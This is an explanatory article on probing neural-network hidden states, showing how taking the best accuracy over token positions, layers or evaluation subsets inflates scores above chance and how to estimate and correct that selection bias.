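# Best-Position Accuracy in Probing: How Taking the Maximum over Token Positions Inflates Scores, and How to Correct for It

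## Probes, token positions and the ways to score a layer

Probing is a way to find out what information a neural network carries while it processes an input. A researcher freezes the network, records the numbers it computes partway through, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from those numbers, such as the colour of an object in a picture or the truth of a sentence. If the probe predicts well on inputs it was not trained on, the researcher concludes that the numbers contain information about the property.

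A large network computes such numbers at hundreds or thousands of places for every input, and researchers often want a single score for each layer. Many use the score of the best token position, called best-position accuracy. This score can be well above chance even when no position in the layer carries information about the property, because trying more positions makes it more likely that one will score high by luck. How serious the problem is depends on which maximum the researcher took and what they use it to claim.

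### Layers, positions and hidden states

A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. This example comes from *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets beginners look inside such models (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector one layer at a time. The vector at one layer and one token is called a hidden state, or an activation in many papers. A token's place in the sequence is its position.

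An image encoder cuts a picture into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector and passes the vectors through its own layers, so a patch has a position just as a token does. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, combine an image encoder with a language model. In Molmo, one of the models that Hannan, Cooper and colleagues studied in *Seeing Beyond Redundancy* (2026), the image vectors come before the text tokens, and the language model processes the whole sequence.

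The hidden states for one input therefore form a grid of layers by positions. A 20-token question in a 32-layer model gives 640 cells. An image of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 positions in every layer, or 18,432 cells over 32 layers. These cells are far from independent, because attention in each layer moves information between positions. In a language model, a hidden state can draw only on its own token and earlier ones, so a hidden state near the start of a question cannot reflect a name that appears at the end.

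### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the linear probe for image networks in the form that most studies still use. For a hidden state *h* and a set of *K* possible labels, the probe computes

$$\operatorname{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Here *W* is a table of weights with one row per label, *b* is a list of *K* offsets, and the softmax function turns the *K* resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. The prediction is the label with the highest probability. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct labels and does not change the network. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many spots at once.

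Suppose a researcher wants to know whether layer 20, at the last token of a question, encodes which of eight colours an object has. The researcher runs 1,000 labelled inputs through the network and saves the vector from that cell each time. They fit *W* and *b* on 800 of the vectors and test the probe on the other 200. If the probe predicts the right colour for 60 of the 200, its held-out accuracy is 30%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

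Accuracy on the 800 training vectors would be worthless as evidence, because with 4,096 entries per vector, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels for 800 examples perfectly, including random ones. The test vectors also have to come from separate inputs, not just from different cells of the training inputs. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight fictional characters, gave every character one of 15 traits, and recorded 32 hidden states per prompt, one at the full stop of each sentence. They put whole prompts into either the training part (80%) or the test part (20%), since hidden states from one prompt share a story and splitting them between the two parts could have inflated the accuracy.

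In their best-known experiment, Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image classifier with 1,000 categories. They first pooled each layer's features over the height and width of the image, so each layer had one vector and one score, with no position to choose. The probes' error on validation images fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. Later studies kept the positions separate, so they had many scores per layer to summarise.

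### One probe for a layer, or one for each position

A shared probe uses the same *W* and *b* at every position in the layer, while separate probes use a different *W* and *b* for each position. If the colour example had 32 positions instead of one, a shared probe would learn from 25,600 vectors (800 inputs times 32 positions), and each of the 32 separate probes would learn from 800. The separate probes would have over a million adjustable numbers in total, compared with about 33,000 for the shared probe.

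A shared probe needs fewer parameters than a separate probe for each position, but it works only if the network represents the information in roughly the same form at every position. Bogdan and Lindsey found that, on the tokens describing a character, their model represents both that character's trait and the previous character's trait, in nearly unrelated directions. The weights that read the two traits had a correlation of 0.11, and a single linear classifier would confuse them. As a compromise, their main probe used four linear classifiers shared across positions and a learned router that weighted them. When they fitted an independent probe for each token and character, they got a similar map of accuracies.

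Training a separate probe for each position requires positions that line up from one input to the next. Hannan and colleagues resized all the images in a dataset to one size, so that each position always covered the same region of the image, and then trained a probe for every position in every layer. Their probes were small neural networks, not linear probes, and they reported the mean and variance of the accuracies. With free text, researchers usually define a position by its role, such as the last token of the prompt.

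Scoring also depends on whether the label belongs to a position or to the whole input. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* (Hewitt, 2019) describes part-of-speech probing, where one shared probe labels each word in a sentence and accuracy is the share of words it labels correctly, so there is no maximum to take over positions. Choosing the best position only becomes an issue when the whole input has one label, such as "the arrow points forward", and the probe could be applied at any position.

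### Why researchers search, and what they compute

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the last generated token as a widely used choice because it can draw on everything before it, though its hidden state is sensitive to noise at the end of the sequence. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the assumption that the model carries its judgement of a sentence forward to the last token. In "Boston is in the US.", for example, a probe on the full stop works only if the model does this. The paper argues that probes should look for the informative tokens instead.

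The choice of token position measurably affects a probe's score. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Across layers and tokens, the scores peaked at the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, with the model Mistral-7b-instruct, the probe scored 0.71 at the last generated token and 0.85 at the answer, measured by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Orgad and colleagues chose the last token of the answer after comparing it with a few neighbours, which is itself a small search. The difference is still unlikely to be luck, because the reported spread of each score was around 0.005 and the answer token scored higher than the last generated token in all six combinations of model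 and dataset in their main comparison.

Often nobody can name the right token in advance. A researcher who does not know where a network stores the direction of an arrow has several hundred patches to consider, and testing all of them is a reasonable way to start. For layer *l* and position *t*, let *f* be the probe, and let a test set *D* hold *n* inputs with labels *y*₁ to *y*ₙ. The position-wise accuracy is the share of inputs that the probe gets right from that one cell:

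$$\operatorname{acc}_{l,t}(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(h_{i,l,t}) = y_i\right]$$

The bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Best-position accuracy is then

$$\operatorname{best}_{l}(D) = \max_{t}\ \operatorname{acc}_{l,t}(D)$$

This formula uses the test set both to choose the best position and to score it. A paper can truthfully call the accuracy "held-out" if the probe's weights were trained on separate data, but the position was still chosen on the test set. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how vision-language models read diagrams, took this maximum in each of several evaluation subsets, averaged the maxima, and compared the result with a chance threshold of one divided by the number of labels.

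A search over fixed positions can also miss information that the hidden states contain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a reasoning model's final answer from its hidden states partway through its reasoning. Linear probes on single tokens stayed near chance, which they attributed to the answer appearing at different tokens in different traces. They succeeded with an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token.

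### Four different maxima

Papers use "maximum" and "best" for several operations that behave very differently on noise. Best-position accuracy uses one position for the whole test set, so every example is scored on the prediction at that position, even when that prediction is wrong.

A much more generous count treats an example as solved if any position gets it right. In symbols, the maximum moves inside the average:

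$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{t}\ \mathbf{1}\left[f(h_{i,l,t}) = y_i\right]$$

This number is never lower than best-position accuracy and is usually far higher. For example, if the predictions for a yes-or-no property at five positions are independent coin flips, all five are wrong on an example with probability 1/2⁵, or about 3%, so about 97% of examples count as solved. The best single position of the five would typically score around 56% on 100 examples. Nobody could turn the 97% into a working detector, because picking the right position for each example requires knowing the answer.

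Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) report a count of this kind in *Hopping Too Late*. They tested whether a model given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" works out John Lennon on the way to Yoko Ono. Instead of training a probe, they took the hidden state at "Imagine" from each layer, inserted it at each layer of a second prompt that invites the model to describe it, and sampled three continuations each time. They counted a case as a success if the intermediate name appeared from any layer, which happened in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the full question correctly. For a 32-layer model, that is roughly 3,000 attempts per question. A model will rarely produce "John Lennon" by accident, so the coin-flip figure does not apply. But if the attempts were independent, an accidental rate of one in a thousand would be enough to produce a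 success in 95% of cases, so a count like this needs to be reported with an estimate of the accidental rate.

A maximum can also be part of the classifier. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) presents a probe that gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented name or fact, and scores a whole name by the highest probability among its tokens. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) applies the same rule to entire answers, so one flagged token is enough to flag the answer. The rule uses only the probe's outputs, not the true label, so it can be applied to new answers. If the token scores are pure noise, true and false answers of the same length will get high maxima equally often, and the detector will perform at chance.

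The remaining maximum is taken over layers. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe per layer and reported the best-performing layer. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) probes for malicious instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads, and evaluates every layer on the test set. It presents the best layer's result as the strongest signal found, not as a test of a procedure for choosing a layer. For practical use, the paper recommends choosing the layer on a small separate set of labelled examples. Orgad and colleagues similarly chose the layer for each token on validation data. A study that picks the best layer and position together searches the entire grid, so the 20-token question from earlier offers 640 chances for a lucky score.

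### Three claims that a score may have to support

The weakest claim is that the information is decodable somewhere in the layer. In Hewitt's version, this means that a particular family of functions (such as linear ones), trained in a particular way on a particular dataset, can predict the property on held-out examples better from features of the hidden states than from a baseline representation. The claim doesn't depend on which position scores highest, but the highest score must exceed what a search of that size would produce by chance.

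The claim that information can be decoded at a particular token position is stronger than the claim that it can be decoded at some position. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) makes the stronger claim about questions of the form "Who is the instructor of the teacher of…", where the model has to pass through several people to reach the answer. Probes at the last token before the answer recovered all of the intermediate people, with 100 candidates at each step and a 1% chance of guessing correctly, while probes at the other tokens had low accuracy. This difference between positions supports the claim. If two positions had nearly equal accuracy, the better one could easily change with a fresh test set, and the data would support only the weaker claim.

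The third claim is that the model uses the information. No probe score can establish this, however carefully the researcher chose the position. Belinkov (2022) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the researcher trains the probe separately, after the model is finished, so its success is evidence about the hidden states but doesn't show whether the model's own predictions depend on the property. Testing for use requires changing something inside the model and observing the output. One way is activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with the one from a different input.

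Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, ran this kind of test on very small models that had learned to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could read the nesting depth from the hidden states, but removing the directions the probes relied on barely changed the models' accuracy. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by about one. Further interventions suggested that the attention step does use the decoded directions to some extent. In a model with 32 billion parameters, Bogdan and Lindsey similarly found that a character's trait can be decoded from the next character's tokens, but that the model does not use that copy when it answers a question such as whether anyone in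 the story is tall.

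## Why the best of many positions beats chance when there is no signal

Suppose a layer carries no information about a yes-or-no property. A probe at any one position can then only guess, and its accuracy on 200 test examples will usually fall between 43% and 57%. If a researcher tries 100 independent positions and reports the best one, that score will average about 59%. The extra nine points come entirely from picking the highest of 100 noisy numbers. On fresh data the chosen position would average 50% again, and the difference between the reported score and this average is called selection optimism.

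### The expected maximum of guessing classifiers

Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, derived the size of this effect for researchers who try many prompts on a language model and report the best. The same mathematics applies to token positions. If there are *K* possible labels, a guessing probe gets each example right with probability *p* = 1/*K*. On *n* test examples, its number of correct answers *X* follows the binomial distribution:

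$$P(X = k) = \binom{n}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Let *F*(*k*) be the probability that *X* is at most *k*. Now take *T* positions whose probes guess independently. The best of them has at most *k* correct answers only if all *T* have at most *k*, and the probability of that is *F*(*k*) multiplied by itself *T* times. The probability that the best has exactly *k* correct is therefore *F*(*k*)ᵀ − *F*(*k* − 1)ᵀ, and the expected best accuracy is

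$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} k\left[F(k)^T - F(k-1)^T\right]$$

On four yes-or-no examples, a probe that guesses at random gets at least three right with probability 5/16, or 31%. With two independent probes, at least one does so with probability 1 − (11/16)², or 53%. The better probe has an expected accuracy of 64%, although each probe alone averages 50%.

When *T* = 1, the formula gives ordinary chance accuracy. Yauney and Mimno found that on 100 yes-or-no examples, ten classifiers that guess at random are enough to raise the expected best accuracy to 57.5%. On 1,000 examples, it takes more than 10,000 such classifiers to reach the same figure.

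### A shortcut, and some typical numbers

For test sets of a few hundred examples or more, the binomial distribution is close to a normal distribution with mean *p* and standard deviation √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This gives a simpler formula:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best}] \approx p + \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\; e_T$$

Here *e*ₜ is the expected maximum of *T* independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where *T* is the number of positions. It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values for up to 200 draws. For larger *T*, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the approximation (0.2069 ln ln *T* + 0.942)⁴.

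For a yes-or-no task with 200 test examples, the standard deviation of accuracy under random guessing is 3.5 percentage points. With eight labels and 800 examples, it is 1.2 points. The table shows the expected best accuracy in both cases if the predictions are random guesses, independent across positions.

| Positions searched | Expected maximum, in standard deviations | Two labels, 200 examples | Eight labels, 800 examples |
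|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 55.4% | 14.3% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 58.9% | 15.4% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 61.5% | 16.3% |

The rise is about three times smaller in the eight-label task. Most of this difference comes from the larger test set, since four times as many examples halve the standard deviation. The lower chance level accounts for the rest. Relative to chance, however, the rise is larger in the eight-label task. With 1,000 positions, the best score is 1.30 times chance, compared with 1.23 times chance in the two-label task. Reporting accuracy as a multiple of chance can therefore make a small increase due to luck look large.

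Each tenfold increase in the number of positions adds less to the expected maximum than the one before. Searching all 18,432 cells of a 32-layer grid with 576 image patches per layer would give an expected maximum of about 4.0 standard deviations above chance, compared with 3.1 for a single layer. Searching one layer therefore produces most of the inflation that searching the whole network would. The inflation shrinks only with the square root of the number of test examples, so removing it by collecting more data takes many examples. Bringing the best of 1,000 positions with no signal within two points of 50% would take about 6,600.

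The effect also appears in practice when the search is over something other than positions. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) describes an experiment in which Varma and Simon tried various settings of a standard classifier on an artificial problem where its true error rate was 50%. The best setting had an estimated error rate of 41.7%, or 58.3% accuracy, even though there was nothing to learn.

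### Positions that make the same guesses

The table assumes independent positions. In practice, researchers test every position on the same examples, and neighbouring patches often have similar hidden states, so their probes make many of the same guesses.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces an example by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Two options are equally good, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the higher estimate is too high on average. If the errors are always identical, the two estimates are the same, and the chosen one is correct on average.

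For more than two positions, suppose every pair of scores has the same correlation *r*, between 0 and 1. *Sharp threshold for alignment of graph databases with Gaussian weights* (2020) uses a standard way to write such variables as a shared part plus individual parts. For scores measured in standard deviations from chance, this gives

$$Z_t = \sqrt{r}\,\xi_0 + \sqrt{1-r}\,\xi_t$$

where all the ξ are independent standard normal draws. The shared part ξ₀ moves all the positions up or down together, so it does not affect which one wins, and it averages zero. Only the individual parts contribute to the expected maximum, which is therefore √(1 − *r*) times its value for independent positions. For 100 positions and 200 yes-or-no examples, the excess over chance falls from 8.9 points to 6.3 if *r* is 0.5, and to 2.8 if *r* is 0.9.

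When scores at different positions are highly correlated, the best score is lower on average, but a single study can still score well above chance because the error shared across positions varies from one test set to the next. With 100 independent positions, the best score averages 58.9%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. With a correlation of 0.9, the average falls to 52.8% but the standard deviation rises to 3.4 points, so a score of 56% would not be unusual.

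Correlation that is strong only between neighbours reduces the excess much less. Suppose 576 patches form 144 groups of four, where the patches within a group always make identical guesses and different groups are independent. The search then has 144 independent attempts instead of 576. The expected maximum falls from 3.08 to 2.63 standard deviations, so the excess shrinks by only 15% even though three quarters of the positions are redundant.

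If the correlations are unknown, there is still an upper limit. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) gives a short proof for normal variables *Z*₁ to *Z*ₜ with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, which may depend on each other in any way. For any positive number δ, the exponential of δ times the maximum is one of the terms in the sum of all the exponentials, so it is no larger than that sum. Each term has an expected value of at most exp(σ²δ²/2). Taking logarithms and applying Jensen's inequality, which here means that an average logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, gives

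$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_t Z_t\right] \le \frac{\ln T}{\delta} + \frac{\sigma^2\delta}{2}$$

Minimizing the right-hand side over δ gives σ√(2 ln *T*). The same argument applies to probe accuracies, with σ = 1/(2√*n*), if the *n* test examples are independent and every position's expected accuracy is at chance. For 100 positions and 200 yes-or-no examples, the expected best accuracy is at most 60.7%, however the positions' accuracies are correlated.

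The limit √(2 ln *T*) is a poor estimate of the typical excess. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, compared it with exact values for independent draws. For 500 draws, the limit is 3.53, but the true expected maximum is 3.04. They recommend against using it as an approximation unless the number of draws is enormous. Subtracting it from a best-position score would usually correct by too much.

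Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to test all candidates on the same examples. They tested eight ways of prompting and sampling from one 7-billion-parameter language model. They repeatedly drew 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and compared the highest score with the true accuracy of the best configuration. The highest score was too high by an average of 3.1 points when all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, and by 18.9 points when each answered its own eight questions. Part of the difference comes from testing each configuration on more questions, and part from shared errors, which cancel when the configurations are compared. Probing studies normally test all positions on the same inputs, so they already have this advantage.

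### Cues that a larger test set does not remove

The excess over chance so far comes only from the limited number of test examples, and it would vanish with unlimited data. Some positions can also score far from chance for reasons that more data would not remove, even though they carry no information about the property under study.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer encodes the direction of an arrow. By accident, 70% of the training images with a forward arrow have a grey mark in one corner, and only 30% of those with a backward arrow do. A probe on that corner patch can learn to predict "forward" whenever the mark is there. If the test images have the same pattern, the probe will score 70%, however many test images there are. If the pattern is reversed in the test images, it will score 30%. With several such cues in different places, some positions may score well above chance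 and others well below. The average over positions may then be close to 50%, but the maximum will be well above it.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows in a controlled experiment that a probe can score above chance on a concept that is absent from the representations. Probes were trained to detect the concept in representations that contained only another feature. Their accuracy was about 50% when the concept and the feature were uncorrelated in the data, and it rose as the correlation increased.

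Probes can also score well below chance. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), probes trained to recognise likely text separated true from false statements well in a set of Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth correlated at 0.95. The same probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a probe trained on one type of lying scored about 0.28 on other kinds of true and false statements, where 0.5 is chance. Both papers tested probes on a different dataset from the one used for training. If a single dataset is split at random, a cue such as likelihood has nearly the same relation to the label in both parts, so it would mostly raise scores. Scores below chance become likely when the test data differ systematically from the training data, as they can when a study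 divides its test set into subsets by content.

Near-duplicates among the test examples can also inflate the best position's accuracy. If 200 test images are 20 versions each of ten diagrams, and a patch looks the same in all versions of a diagram, the probe at that patch gives only ten separate predictions, not 200. If the label is also the same for all versions of a diagram, the standard deviation of the probe's accuracy is 16 points instead of 3.5. The best of ten independent positions would then average 74% with no signal, compared with the 55% in the table.

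The location of the best position can be a warning sign, if a study reports it. Yoshida and colleagues found that in LLaVA1.5, one of the vision-language models they probed, accuracy was higher on background patches than on the patches that showed the diagram's nodes. This may be harmless, because attention can copy information about a node into a background patch. But a cue in the background would produce the same result, and readers can't tell which explanation is right from the best accuracy alone.

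### When some positions do carry information

The highest observed score is still biased upward when there is a real signal. Call a position's accuracy on unlimited data of the same kind its true accuracy, and let *a* be the highest true accuracy of any position. The observed score of the position with true accuracy *a* averages *a*, and the highest observed score is never lower than that position's score, so it averages at least *a*. The position that produced the highest score has a true accuracy of at most *a*, so on average its score is at least as high as its true accuracy. Van Hasselt notes that economists, decision analysts and machine-learning researchers have all rediscovered this result. He also proved that the highest score is correct on average if and only if every position with true accuracy *a* always gets the highest observed score.

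The size of the error depends on how close the options' true values are. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated three options with equally spaced true values and independent errors with a standard deviation of one. When the true values were equal, the highest estimate was too high by 0.85 standard deviations. The excess was 0.54 at a spacing of one standard deviation, 0.21 at two, and 0.07 at three. These figures replace those in their 2006 article, where a simulation error put the excess at a spacing of one at only 0.22. The overestimate therefore persists at larger gaps than the original results indicated.

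For a probe with a true accuracy of about 70%, measured on 200 examples, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 3.2 percentage points. If one position has a true accuracy of 70% and 99 others are at chance, the informative position almost always scores highest, and its score is close to correct. If 20 positions all have a true accuracy of 70% and their errors are independent, the best score will average 76%. A network could plausibly spread the same information over many positions like this, but probes at those positions will tend to fail on the same examples, which reduces the inflation.

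When the signal is weak, the highest-scoring position is often the wrong one. Suppose one position has a true accuracy of 56% and the other 99 are at chance. The highest score among those 99 will average 58.9%, so the informative position scores highest less than a quarter of the time. The layer does contain information in this case, but the position the study reports will usually have scored highest by chance.

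We can't recover the true value by subtracting the expected excess, because the excess depends on the true accuracies, which are unknown. Van Hasselt cites proofs that for normal variables, and for several other families of distributions, no formula gives an unbiased estimate of the highest true value in every case. The normal approximation also fails near 100%, where scores have little room to be too high. Viakhirev and colleagues tested sets of eight classifiers that all had true accuracies above 95%, with eight separate test items for each classifier. A normal model predicted that the best score would be nearly eight points too high, but the actual excess was between 2.1 and 2.4 points.

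### Why best-position scores are hard to compare

Two best-position scores can differ just because one search had more positions. On 200 yes-or-no examples with no signal, the best of 20 independent text tokens averages 56.6%, and the best of 576 image patches averages 60.9%. A researcher might conclude that the property is easier to read from the image than from the text. Lengthening a prompt from 20 to 200 tokens would raise its score by about three points. Increasing the image resolution from 24 by 24 patches to 48 by 48 would raise the score by at most 1.4 points, and probably less, because smaller patches resemble their neighbours more.

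The same problem arose long ago in decision-tree learning. A tree-building algorithm scores each attribute by its best split, so an attribute with many possible splits gets more chances at a high score than one with only two values. The algorithm therefore tends to choose attributes with many values, even when they are useless for prediction.

Layers of one network usually have the same number of positions, but their scores may still not be comparable, because the correlation between positions can change with depth. If attention makes hidden states more alike across positions in later layers, the best position's excess over chance will shrink there. With 576 positions and no signal anywhere, best-position accuracy would average 59.7% in a layer where the correlation between positions is 0.2, and 54.9% where it is 0.8. On a graph, this drop would look like information fading in later layers.

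The maximum also hides real differences between layers. The next table shows this for hypothetical layers with 100 independent positions, tested on 200 yes-or-no examples. In each layer, 99 positions perform at chance and one has the true accuracy shown.

| True accuracy of the one informative position | Expected best-position accuracy |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 58.9% |
| 56% | 59.4% |
| 60% | 61.0% |
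| 65% | 65.1% |
| 70% | 70.0% |

A true difference of ten points between the first and third layers in the table shrinks to about two. Chance alone brings the best position to about 59%, so signals below or near that level barely change the score. A flat curve over layers might therefore mean that the information is equally available at every layer, that it is available at none, or that it varies but stays too weak to show.

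Taking the maximum can reverse the ranking of two layers. A layer with one position at a true accuracy of 65% and 99 positions at chance has an expected score of 65.1%. If another layer has 100 positions that each have a true accuracy of 62%, and the correlation between their scores is 0.5, its expected score is about 68%, even though its best position has a lower true accuracy. The second layer may well be more informative overall, since the information is present at every position, but best-position accuracy does not measure that.

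### How often the correction changes a result

Yauney and Mimno tested how much the choice of baseline matters in experiments like those in published work, taking the maximum over prompts rather than token positions. They used six language models with about seven billion parameters each, compressed to make the tasks harder. The 16 multiple-choice tasks came from BIG-bench Lite, a collection of language-model tests, and were limited to 200 examples each. For each combination of model, task and number of worked examples in the prompt (one, two or four), they tried up to 200 different choices of worked examples and kept the highest accuracy, which gave 288 results.

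Of these, 255 were above ordinary chance. Yauney and Mimno compared them with the expected best of as many guessing classifiers as there were prompts, and 56 of the 255, or 22%, were not above this stronger baseline. Five of the 16 tasks, on which the models did badly, accounted for 51 of the 56. On eight tasks, every result above ordinary chance was also above the stronger baseline. In two published sets of experiments with only ten prompts per result and generally stronger performance, 3.3% and 6.0% of the results above ordinary chance were not above the stronger baseline. In a third, with 320 prompt formats and 1,000 examples per task, the figure was 9.8%.

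They also checked whether the stronger baseline helps predict performance on new data. They split each task at random 100 times, chose the best prompt on three quarters of the examples and tested it on the rest. The chosen prompt was above chance on the new examples 73% of the time. Predicting this whenever the prompt's score on the first three quarters beat ordinary chance was right in 82% of cases, but gave many false positives. Using the stronger baseline instead was right in 79% of cases, but a prompt that beat it was more likely to be above chance on the new examples.

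The 22% figure cannot be applied directly to probing. The baseline assumes independent guesses, but prompts given to the same model probably produce many of the same answers, so it may be too strict for some of the 56 results. Yauney and Mimno leave this dependence to future work. Positions in a layer are correlated differently from prompts, and a search over an image can involve several times as many candidates. The baseline is also an average, which the best of many guessing classifiers will exceed about half the time, so a score slightly above it is not statistically significant.

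## Averaging best-position scores over evaluation subsets

The calculations so far are for one search over one test set. Yoshida and colleagues instead split the test set into subsets, one for each arrangement of the diagram, and averaged the best score from each. When the subsets are the same size, this mean of maxima is at least as high as the best-position accuracy on the whole test set, and it can be much higher.

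The table shows this with invented accuracies for three positions in two subsets of equal size.

| | Subset 1 | Subset 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 56% | 46% | 51% |
| Position 2 | 49% | 55% | 52% |
| Position 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Highest in the column | 56% | 55% | 52% |

The mean of maxima is 55.5%, the average of 56% and 55%. The maximum of the mean is 52%, the score of position 2. In each subset, the highest score is at least as high as position 2's score, so the average of the highest scores can't be below position 2's average. The same argument works for any number of positions and for any *M* subsets *D*₁ to *D*ₘ:

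$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_{t}\ \operatorname{acc}_{l,t}(D_j)\ \ \ge\ \ \max_{t}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\operatorname{acc}_{l,t}(D_j)$$

The mean of the maxima equals the maximum of the mean only if the same position has the highest score, or ties for it, in every subset. Otherwise, different positions score highest in different subsets, either by luck or because the location of the information really varies. The mean of the maxima is misleading if the cause is luck, and the maximum of the mean is misleading if the location varies.

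### When no position carries information

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 yes-or-no test examples and 100 independent positions, none of which carries any information. The expected-maximum formula predicts that the best position over all 1,000 examples will score about 54%. If the researcher splits the examples into ten subsets of 100, each position's accuracy within a subset has a standard deviation of 5 points instead of 1.6, and the expected best score in each subset rises to about 62.5%. Averaging the ten best scores still gives about 62.5%, because all ten are too high by the same amount on average.

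The standard error of this mean is about 0.7 points. The best of 100 independent scores varies less than a single score (by 2.1 points here, compared with 5), and averaging over ten subsets reduces the variation further. The mean is therefore about 18 standard errors above 50%, even though the data contain no signal.

The next table shows scores for different numbers and sizes of subsets, again with 100 independent positions and no signal. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score over repeated test sets.

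| Subsets | Examples in each | Expected mean of maxima | Standard deviation of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 54.0% | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 200 | 58.9% | 0.7 points |
| 10 | 100 | 62.5% | 0.7 points |
| 20 | 50 | 67.6% | 0.7 points |
| 40 | 100 | 62.5% | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 400 | 56.3% | 0.3 points |

The first four rows use the same 1,000 examples. Splitting them into *M* subsets multiplies the excess over chance by about √*M* and hardly changes the standard deviation. The last two rows use 4,000 examples. The extra examples make the score more precise whether they go into more subsets or larger ones, but only larger subsets bring the score closer to 50%.

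*On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It covers averages in which each term applies a nonlinear function, such as a maximum, to an estimate from a limited sample. Adding more terms drives the variance to zero, but the average generally stays biased unless each term's sample also grows.

Correlation between positions reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If every pair of positions has a correlation of 0.9, the ten subsets of 100 give an average of about 54%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. On a single test set of 100 examples, a score of 54% would be unremarkable because the errors that the positions share could produce it. Averaging over ten subsets cancels most of the shared error but not the bias, so the average is more than two and a half standard errors above chance.

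Optimisation researchers use the same kind of average deliberately. *Bounding Optimality Gap in Stochastic Optimization via Bagging* (Lam and Qian, 2018) describes a method that divides the data into batches, finds the lowest average cost in each batch, and averages these minima. This average tends to be too low, so subtracting a margin for sampling error gives a lower limit on the true minimum cost. For accuracies, the mean of maxima plus a margin gives an upper limit on the true accuracy of the best position. A mean of maxima of 53% with a small standard error would therefore be good evidence that no position has a true accuracy of 60%. But to show that a property is decodable, a researcher needs a lower limit above chance, and the mean of maxima does not provide one.

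### When the information moves between subsets

Now suppose the label is the shape of a target object, with five possible shapes, so that guessing gives 20% accuracy. The target is in patch 1 in one layout and in patch 2 in the other. A probe predicts the shape well from the patch that contains the target and is at chance on the other patch.

| | Layout 1 | Layout 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 90% | 20% | 55% |
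| Patch 2 | 20% | 90% | 55% |
| Highest in the column | 90% | 90% | 55% |

The mean of maxima is 90% and the maximum of the mean is 55%. The first figure is the right one for measuring whether the shape can be decoded somewhere in the layer. The second is the accuracy of a probe that has to use the same patch in both layouts. With ten layouts and the target in a different patch each time, the second figure would fall to 27%, even though the layer would contain just as much information.

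A working detector could reach this 90% score, because the right patch depends only on the layout, which is visible in the image.

Noise adds very little to the score in this example. With a few hundred images per layout, no patch with a true accuracy of 20% will come close to 90% by luck.

Researchers who study brain waves must also choose whether to average first or find the peak first. *Larger error negativity peak amplitudes for accuracy versus speed instructions* explains that they usually average many trials and then measure the peak of the average, because single trials are too noisy for reliable peak detection. But if the peak varies in timing across trials, the average is flatter than the individual waves, so a difference in peak height between two conditions may only mean that the timing varied more in one of them.

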